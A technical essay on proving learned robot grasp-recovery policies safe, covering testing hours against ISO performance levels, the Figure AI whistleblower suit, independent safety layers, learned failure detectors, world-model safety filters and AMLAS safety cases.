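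This part of the argument rests more on reasoning than on data. The recovery tests described here counted finished tasks but didn't measure whether people could predict the arm's movements. A slow retry by a light arm may be easy to predict.

### Faults that successful recovery hides

The robot in the earlier example misses 1% of its grasps, or 4.8 in an eight-hour shift, and needs a visit after each miss. Its owner then installs a policy that recovers from 90% of misses. Over the following months, the rubber on the gripper wears down until the miss rate reaches 5%.

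| | Misses per shift | Visits per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Good gripper, no learned recovery | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Good gripper, 90% recovery | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Worn gripper, 90% recovery | 24 | 2.4 |

Staff visit the robot half as often as they did before the new policy, even though its gripper is worn, so they may see no reason to inspect it. The robot makes five times as many recovery movements, but staff may discover the fault only when the gripper drops something heavy.

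A drifting camera could be even harder to notice. A policy with the kind of physical understanding its developers hope for would learn from each miss to aim further to one side, which would mask the drift until the policy could no longer compensate.

The danger comes from recoveries that nobody records, so the owner can avoid much of it by recording every miss, including those the robot repairs.

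### How much testing would prove it safe

A robot's ability to recover could be judged against the reliability required of industrial safety functions. These are parts of the control system, such as a protective stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades them by performance level, and Performance Level d allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours.

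If dangerous recoveries happen at random with an average rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ after seeing none, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives:

t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

If λ is one in a million, the test time t is about 3 million hours, or 342 years for a single robot running nonstop. A robot that misses 0.6 grasps an hour would perform about 1.8 million recoveries in that time. If a dangerous event occurs during the test, the test has to run longer.

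| Dangerous events during the test | Hours needed | Recoveries at 0.6 an hour | Time for 1,000 robots working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | 375 days |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 2.8 million | 593 days |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 3.8 million | 787 days |

Forcing misses would speed this up. At two minutes each, 1.8 million misses would take 60,000 hours, or 25 days across 100 test stations. But the result would apply to real homes and factories only if the forced misses resembled natural ones in kind and frequency, and the tests would leave out the failures that worry people most, which are those nobody thought to force.

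Current tests are far smaller than this. Even if a run of 300 forced misses produced no dangerous event, about 1% of recoveries could still be dangerous. At 0.6 recoveries an hour, that would mean one dangerous recovery every 167 hours, a rate 6,000 times the yardstick.

The yardstick is also stricter than it may look, because it measures how often a safety function fails, not how often people are injured. A protective stop that fails while nobody is near the robot still counts as a failure. A robot could have one dangerous recovery in 100,000 hours and still injure people less than once in a million hours, if people were within reach for less than a tenth of the time and their presence didn't make a dangerous recovery more likely. The second condition is doubtful if people reach in to help.

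Engineers usually estimate a protective stop's failure rate from data on its components, its duplicate channels and the faults its self-checks can detect, rather than by running it for 3 million hours. Nobody has comparable data for the parts of a neural network. A network's dangerous errors come from what it learned, not from worn parts, so two copies will make the same mistake when they receive the same images.

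#### Evidence that expires

Each new version of the policy raises the question of safety again. If a company updated its robots every 90 days and each one worked eight hours a day, it would need about 4,200 robots to collect 3 million hours of operation before the next update. Those robots would already be working near people, so the public would be exposed to the new version before testing had shown whether it was safe.

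In ordinary software, engineers can see which lines changed, so it is often reasonable to assume that a small update leaves most of the old evidence intact. This assumption is weaker for a learned policy, because further training changes numbers throughout the network, and the results for WMPO and CureWM showed that it can alter a robot's behaviour a lot, for better or worse. To keep relying on the old evidence, a company would need new evidence that the updated policy recovers as safely as the old one.

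#### What software engineers concluded earlier

This difficulty predates learned robots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that statistical methods can't quantify the reliability of life-critical software because they would require an impractical amount of testing. They also reject reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. A robotics company that pointed to steadily improving recovery rates would be making a similar argument. Such a trend can show that a policy is improving without showing that its rarest failures have become rare enough.

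Another shortcut is to add a second system to catch the errors of the first. Butler and Finelli point out that, in ordinary software, this approach assumes separately written versions fail independently. Suppose two robot policies each make a dangerous choice in one recovery out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both go wrong in one recovery out of a million. If a tenth of the errors are shared because both policies learned from similar data, both go wrong in about one out of 10,000. The second policy then reduces dangerous errors tenfold instead of a thousandfold, and testers would need a great many recoveries to tell the two cases apart.

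Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

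These arguments don't make the proof impossible for robots. Life-critical software, such as flight control, often has to meet much stricter targets than one failure in a million hours, and a large fleet of robots can collect a few million hours in a year. But the proof can't be completed before the robots are in wide use, and a company that keeps changing the policy may never collect enough hours on one version to complete it.

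### What the safety rules cover

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the "robot application", meaning the robot together with its gripper, the objects it handles, its task program and the supporting machinery (ISO, 2025).

ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. An arm that is safe beside people when it moves sponges may not be safe when it moves knives. A learned policy is arguably part of the task program, so replacing the policy also changes the validated application.

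Both parts contain clauses on protective stops, unexpected start-up and restart. A protective stop halts the robot to protect someone, such as when a person comes too close. A restart interlock then keeps the machine from restarting by itself until someone resets it or another specified condition is met. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, notes that the 2025 revision changed the provisions on restart and reset. It also says that a "normal stop" should make people less likely to misuse the emergency stop, and that it must not accidentally drop the load.

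A restart interlock doesn't prevent a robot from retrying a missed grasp, because a missed grasp doesn't cause a protective stop. The interlock matters when someone reaches for the cup and the arm halts. The task is still unfinished, so the policy will probably keep producing movements towards the cup, and the interlock has to block them. If the policy could clear the stop by itself, it would become part of the safety function, and its developer would have to prove that it is safe in that role.

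ISO also says it cannot list every significant hazard because robot applications vary too much. Engineers have to assess the risks of each application, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. They can easily foresee that someone might reach in to help a robot that is failing at its task.

None of this applies to household robots. Part 2 excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can access, healthcare, and the lifting or transporting of people. According to ANSI, the US standards body, Part 1 also excludes household products and the lifting of people. The most widely used robot standard therefore doesn't cover homes, where failures vary most, or patients, who most need the robot to finish its movement.

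A different standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people or help them move. It fits a home robot better, but according to ISO's proposal for its new standard on balancing robots, the existing rules don't cover robots that balance.

ISO standards are voluntary, but they can help a manufacturer show that it complies with the law. European countries had until September 2025 to adopt Part 1 of ISO 10218 as a national standard. An annex to the European text, included in Slovakia's edition, *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), relates the standard to the essential requirements of the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive.

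In 2023 the EU adopted Regulation 2023/1230 to replace that directive from January 2027. Under the regulation, an independent body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. It is open to argument whether this wording covers a network that stops learning once the robot leaves the factory. A policy that only tries to pick up cups, while a conventional protective stop protects people, would not fall into this category because it does not ensure a safety function. The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which can include those that serve as safety components.

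### The lawsuit against Figure

The best-known dispute over the safety of humanoid robots near people concerns the US company Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. Figure says it fired him for poor performance, calls his allegations falsehoods, and says it will discredit them in court.

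Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no process for assessing the robots' risks. In July 2025 he measured how hard a robot could hit. He says it moved at superhuman speed and hit with 20 times the force at which people start to feel pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

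He also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee standing next to it. Gruendel says he then pushed for an emergency stop button to protect staff, and that the company cooperated at first but later largely abandoned the effort. He also alleges that Figure dropped another safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked.

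Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. Gruendel's lawyer says the case may be among the first whistleblower cases about the safety of humanoid robots.

Even if every allegation is true, the case is weak evidence about recovery, because Gizmodo doesn't report what the robot was trying to do when it hit the refrigerator or whether a learned policy was controlling it. The alleged measurements are relevant to how much harm an unexpected movement, such as a retry, could cause. A robot as strong as Gruendel describes could injure someone far more seriously than a weak arm that bruises a person's hand while reaching for a cup at the wrong moment.

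The alleged lack of incident reporting would make safety harder to prove, because the calculation of 3 million hours assumes that someone notices and records every dangerous event. If a company records only half of them, it needs 6 million hours without a recorded event to support the same claim, and if it records none, no number of hours can support it.

Thubron also reports that Figure expects more than 200,000 of its robots to be working in factories and homes by 2029. If each worked 2,000 hours a year and averaged one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet would have 400 dangerous failures a year. Most of these might hurt nobody, but one per million hours is not too strict a standard for a fleet of that size.

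### If no safety function depends on recovery

Supporters of learned recovery reasonably answer most of these objections by saying that nobody has to prove recovery safe if people's safety doesn't depend on it. A conventional controller, separate from the policy, can limit the arm's speed and force and stop it when someone comes too close. ISO 10218 already provides for both methods, which it calls "power and force limiting" and "speed and separation monitoring". Engineers still have to show that this controller works, but they know how to do that, and they don't need to know why the policy moves as it does.

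For the cup robot, this removes most of what the company would have to prove. If the policy fails to regrasp the cup, the cup stays on the table, which is a minor inconvenience. If it swings the arm in a strange direction, the limits apply just as they would to a normal movement. The company can update the policy every week, provided that the limits don't depend on it and still suit the task. The 3 million hours were needed because recovery was treated as a safety function, and here it isn't one.

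The reply also addresses the worry about correlated errors. The mistake that caused the first miss may spoil the second attempt, but that doesn't matter as long as the protective stop uses its own sensors and doesn't share the mistake.

A limit on contact force works less well for harm that the arm doesn't cause directly. It won't prevent a robot from tipping a pan of hot water over someone during its third attempt to grip the handle. Every retry near a person is also another occasion on which the protective stop has to work. Engineers can reduce much of this risk by restricting what the robot handles and how often it may retry, but they have to assess the risk for the particular task.

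In some uses, a robot can't simply stop when something goes wrong, for example if its grip slips while it is lifting someone out of bed. Recovery is then a safety function, whatever the manufacturer calls it, and must be proven as fully as any other. A robot can also take on this role gradually. If a factory sends its attendants home because the robot nearly always clears its own jams, and an uncleared jam can start a fire, people's safety now depends on recovery even though the software hasn't changed.

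## Limits and checks under which learned recovery could be used

People can rely on a robot's recovery to finish a task or to keep someone from harm. A café owner whose robot clears tables relies on recovery for the task, and if it fails, some cups are left on the tables. A patient whom a robot is lifting out of bed relies on recovery for his safety. Designers can tell which kind of reliance a use involves by asking what would happen if recovery never worked. A policy that recovers from half its misses may be good enough if the only result would be unfinished work, but not if someone could be hurt.

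Supporters of learned recovery propose using a conventional controller as an independent safety layer. With this layer, the café owner can rely on learned recovery to complete the task without anyone relying on it for safety. The layer sits between the learned policy and the motors and has its own sensors for detecting people. The policy can't change the layer's limits, switch it off or clear a stop.

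### Stopping before the robot reaches someone

In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor repeatedly measures the distance to the nearest person, and the layer stops the robot if that distance is too short. A simplified version of the formula in robot safety standards is:

S = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d + C

Here S is the smallest safe distance, v_p is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time t_r runs from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes start to work, and t_s is the time the robot then needs to stop. The robot travels a distance d while braking, and d is v_r × t_s / 2 if it slows at a constant rate. C is an extra distance that allows for measurement errors and for how far a hand can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

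As an illustration, let the person walk at 1.6 m/s and the robot move at 0.5 m/s, with 0.1 seconds to react, 0.3 seconds to stop and 0.15 m of allowances:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 + 0.15 ≈ 0.9 m

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 m of this, so slowing the arm doesn't help much by itself. At 0.1 m/s with the same stopping time, the robot still needs about 0.8 m. If the slower arm can also stop in 0.1 seconds, 0.5 m is enough. A child running at 3 m/s raises the original distance to about 1.5 m. The allowance could be much larger in practice, for example if the sensor detects a person's legs but not an outstretched arm.

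The layer must be able to interrupt an action chunk. DreamZero's chunks last 1.6 seconds. If a stop had to wait for a chunk to finish, the reaction time could rise from 0.1 to 1.6 seconds. The required separation distance S would then be about 4.1 m, which is more than many kitchens have room for. A layer that acts directly on the motors avoids this delay.

### Limiting force and overriding the policy

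If people have to work within the robot's reach, the layer can limit how hard it hits them. When an arm strikes a hand that is free to move away, a simple estimate of the peak force is:

F = v × √(μ × k)

Here v is the speed of impact, μ is the combined effective mass of the arm and the hand, and k is the stiffness of the hand. With illustrative values of 0.5 kg and 75,000 N/m, the force is about 97 newtons at 0.5 m/s and 19 newtons at 0.1 m/s. Retrying slowly therefore reduces the force of a collision much more than it shortens the safe distance. If the hand is trapped against the table, the motors can keep pushing after the impact, so the layer must also limit their force.

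In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, a design for using a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify. Simplex pairs that controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch selects which of the two moves the machine. The complicated controller stays in control only while the simple one could still bring the machine to a safe state.

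For the cup robot, the learned policy is the complicated controller, and the simple one brakes the arm and holds it still. Before each small movement, the switch checks whether the movement would leave the arm far enough from the nearest person to stop in time. If not, the simple controller takes over. This controller needs no information about cups, but the switch must act while the person is still at least 0.9 m away.

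Simplex works only if the robot has a safe state to reach. For a humanoid, the simple controller may also have to keep it balanced, and a robot holding a patient may have no safe state.

Even a perfect stop doesn't control what the robot is carrying. If a glass slips out of a motionless gripper 0.9 m above the floor, it lands about 0.4 seconds later. A limit on force doesn't prevent burns from hot soup. Sharp edges are dangerous even at low force, because 19 newtons on an edge of 1 mm² produce 200 times the pressure of the same force on 2 cm² of soft padding. Engineers therefore have to restrict the objects as well as the movements, for instance by giving the robot plastic cups when children are around.

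### Learned detectors and their false alarms

The safety layer can protect people without knowing whether the cup is in the gripper, but the robot has to detect a missed grasp before it can correct it. A simple rule is enough to detect a miss when the gripper has closed completely and measures no load. Learned detectors could also find failures that are harder to define, such as a badly folded towel.

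*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. In its most consistent version, a network learns to turn the robot's observations from these runs into something close to random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce unusually large values, which the detector uses as a warning score.

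Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the alarm threshold using the scores of further successful runs. At a level of 10%, at most 10% of new successful runs should set off an alarm, provided the new runs resemble the earlier ones. This guarantee limits false alarms but sets no minimum for the share of failures the detector catches.

FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on two towel tasks with a physical robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Both figures use whichever scoring method did best in each setting, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably get lower accuracy. The check took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step in simulation, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that compares 256 possible actions.

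A detector with this accuracy could raise far more false alarms than true ones on a robot that rarely misses. The earlier robot makes 60 grasps an hour and misses 1% of them. If its detector caught 75% of the misses but also flagged 25% of the good grasps, it would raise about 15 false alarms an hour and one true alarm about every two hours. If each alarm triggered a retry, the robot would keep putting down cups it was already holding properly, and each of those movements would be an unnecessary risk to people nearby.

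False alarms become more common when the scene changes. Xu, Nguyen and their team gave the robot a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, or a towel in a new colour. With thresholds set on ordinary scenes, most versions of the detector did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. The team suggests that the robot moved more slowly and jerkily in these scenes even when it succeeded. They also found that the detector's scores sometimes depended more on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was closed, than on the images.

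*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads a VLA's internal features instead. A small network is trained on successful and failed runs to turn these features into a failure score, and computing the score adds less than a millisecond. On simulated tasks absent from the detector's training, a failed run had about a 78% chance of scoring higher than a successful one. In some examples, the VLA missed a grasp but continued to the placing movement, and the detector raised an alarm. The VLA's features evidently contained signs of the failure, but the VLA did not correct its movements.

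Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested the same kind of detector on a physical arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With the VLA π0, SAFE averaged 0.41, while flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. The comparison is harsh because more than half of the runs failed, which raises the score for flagging every run, even though a detector that does so is useless in practice. The average also includes thresholds that nobody would choose, but 0.41 is still a poor result for a detector meant to cope with unfamiliar scenes.

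When Rajaprakash and colleagues added altered scenes and instructions to the detector's training and calibration, its score rose to 0.54. With another VLA, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 earned by flagging everything. A detector therefore needs to be calibrated under conditions like those the robot will meet, which is hard to arrange for a home.

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) tries to reduce false alarms by having a vision-language model discard harmless anomalies, such as a change in the background, but that model could also discard a real failure.

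### Filters that veto movements

A world-model filter tries to block a movement before it does any damage. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one to keep a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. They trained its world model on 1,300 recordings, including 1,000 of random movements and 150 in which sweets spilled. A classifier then learned to give scenes with a spill a negative score, ℓ(z). The filter estimates:

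V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach}

Here z is the world model's compressed description of the scene, and z′ is its prediction for the next moment. V is negative if a spill has become unavoidable, even if the sweets are still in the bag. Before each movement, the filter predicts the result. If V would be too low, the filter replaces the policy's movement with the one it predicts will be safest.

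Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter with a policy that they had deliberately trained to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter let a well-trained policy work normally. However, it failed to prevent spills from some bags of M&M's, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags it had trained on. They excluded runs in which the robot missed the bag, so the results don't show whether the filter would make a retry safer.

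The filter depends on its world model to predict danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without examples of a simulated car entering a dangerous area. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The researchers therefore trained several small networks on the same prediction task. Where the networks' predictions differ widely, the new filter treats the outcome as a failure and steers the robot away from it.

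The test used a simulated arm that had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without making the top one fall off. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Unfinished | Movements overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier filter, without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| New filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
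| Version that also counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The new filter halved the failure rate but overrode more than a third of the movements. The most cautious version avoided slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the runs unfinished. Even the lowest of these failure rates is far too high for a system that has to protect people. Seo and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, and they warn that predictions can be wrong even in situations the filter classifies as familiar.

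World models can also help a robot choose between movements without making it safer. In *DREAMSTEER*, Cui, Arnaud and colleagues use a world model to predict the results of several candidate movements, including simple ones such as opening the gripper. The robot carries out the one predicted to make the most progress on the task. Its success rate with unfamiliar objects rose from 23.75% to 66.25%. But the scoring measures only progress, so it could favour the quickest route to a cup even if that route passes a child's hand.

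### Errors that the policy and the filter share

A filter that uses the policy's own model may miss the policy's mistakes. A transparent glass may barely register in a VLA's internal features, so a detector that reads those features, such as SAFE, may detect no problem. A WAM that wrongly predicts the glass will rise with the gripper could select a lift for that reason, and a filter using the same prediction would allow it.

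Giving the filter its own world model removes only some of its overlap with the policy. In a simulated test by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter used the same world model as the policy and reduced the share of runs with toppled blocks from 36% to 20%. On the physical arm, the filter had its own world model, but it and the policy both relied on camera images, so glare on a lens could cause errors in both. The two tests used different tasks, so the results don't show how much a separate model helps. Researchers could measure this by moving a camera 3 cm or using transparent objects, then counting how often the policy and the filter make the same mistake.

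The safety layer avoids this problem best if it uses no learned model and measures distance with a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner. Learned checks can still be useful alongside it, provided they can only trigger additional stops. If a learned filter could also overrule the layer and let the arm move, people's safety would depend on the filter.

### A rule for one recovery

For a robot that can safely stand still, these measures fit into a short procedure.

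1. **Detect the failure.** The gripper has closed completely and measures no load, or a learned detector raises an alarm.
2. **Hold still if that is safe.** The robot discards the rest of its action chunk. If holding is unsafe, for instance because a pan is slipping, it carries out a response that engineers have tested for that object.
3. **Check for people.** The robot waits until the safety layer's sensors show that everyone is far enough away.
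4. **Retry slowly.** The policy chooses the movement, and the layer enforces a lower speed and force.
5. **Cap the attempts.** The robot gets one or two retries, and none if the object has tipped over, broken or disappeared.
6. **Log everything.** The robot records each miss, even if the retry works, so that a worn gripper doesn't go unnoticed.
7. **Call a person.** If the retries fail, or if the robot can't tell what went wrong, it stays still and asks for help.

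The last step differs from the approach in *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which corrects only the types of failure it was trained to correct in simulation. If the system doesn't recognise a failure, the original policy carries on, which is risky near people if that policy caused the failure. Its vision-language model compares images taken 15 seconds apart. If the model runs only when a new image arrives, the robot could carry an empty gripper to the shelf before the model detects the missed grasp. The system completed 61.7% of its tasks on a physical robot, so it can be useful, but it needs a separate, faster check for people.

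The cap is low because a failed retry is a sign that the object is hard to grasp. In the earlier example with transparent cups, the first retry repaired 36 of every 100 misses. Nearly all the remaining cups would be transparent, and the robot grasps those only 20% of the time, so a second retry would repair 13 more and a third only 10. Each attempt could also knock a cup off the table.

Better corrections could justify a different cap. In *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a world model to turn successful demonstrations into failures with known corrections. They trained a vision-language model on more than 120,000 of these pairs to give instructions such as moving the gripper a few steps to one side. On a physical robot, the model recovered from 46% of failures without further training on that robot, so a person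 would still have to deal with the rest.

Suppose a robot in a family kitchen reaches for a drinking glass while a child stands 2 m away. Its gripper closes beside the glass. The sensors detect that the gripper is fully closed with no load, so the robot abandons the lift and holds still. The child sees the motionless arm and comes over to pick up the glass. The safety layer locks the arm when the child is 1.5 m away, a distance the engineers chose to allow for a running child. The policy can't then carry out another reach, even if it has already planned one.

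If the child takes the glass, the robot has nothing left to retry and reports that the task has changed. If the child leaves the glass and walks away, an adult can confirm that the area is clear and release the stop. The arm then approaches at 0.1 m/s. If it nudges the glass without gripping it, the robot may get one more attempt. If that also fails, it logs the misses and asks the adult to move the glass.

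Even with this procedure and the child well out of the arm's reach, a slow nudge could still push the glass off the table and scatter broken pieces on the floor. The robot could be programmed not to retry when a glass is near the edge. Limiting it to plastic cups would be safer, because nobody would have to rely on it to locate the edge correctly.

### What a safety case would have to prove

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method, published by researchers at the University of York, for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Developers first describe the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to, then turn these into measurable safety requirements. Next, they show that their data suit the requirements and justify how they trained the model. They then verify the model on data kept separate from its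 training, and finally show that it still meets the requirements when running in the robot.

If the safety case depends on a learned detector for missed grasps, the developers might require it to catch at least 99% of misses within 0.2 seconds, for a stated set of cups and lighting conditions. Their data would have to include the transparent and wet cups that the robot is most likely to miss. If the detector caught all of about 300 independent test misses, the developers would have 95% confidence that it meets the 99% target, as in the earlier calculation for forced misses. They would also have to measure the delay on the robot's own computer while the policy is running.

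The rest of the case needs other kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot stops in time, whatever the policy does | Measured stopping times, failure data for the sensors and brakes, and tests with the worst movements the policy could command |
| Permitted contact doesn't injure anyone | Force and pressure measurements with every permitted object, judged against limits suitable for a child |
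| Holding still is safe after a failure | Tests in which each permitted object slips, tips or sticks |
| Retries don't create new dangers | Forced misses with the final policy, counting spills, breakages and objects knocked down |
| The detector catches misses | The AMLAS evidence, including tests for errors that it shares with the policy |
| The policy finishes its tasks | Recovery rates for each type of failure, which count as safety evidence only if someone's safety depends on them |

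AMLAS structures the argument, but the developers still have to justify their targets and convince an assessor that the evidence is sufficient. If they leave the detector out of the safety case, they don't have to prove its accuracy to this standard, but they still have to show that its false alarms don't make the robot do anything dangerous.

If the company updates only the policy, it can keep the evidence about stopping times and contact, but it has to repeat the retry tests. It also has to retest the detector if the detector, like SAFE, uses the policy's internal features.

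For a robot that lifts patients, the recovery rate is itself safety evidence, and the developers would have to apply AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine-learned components, to the whole policy.
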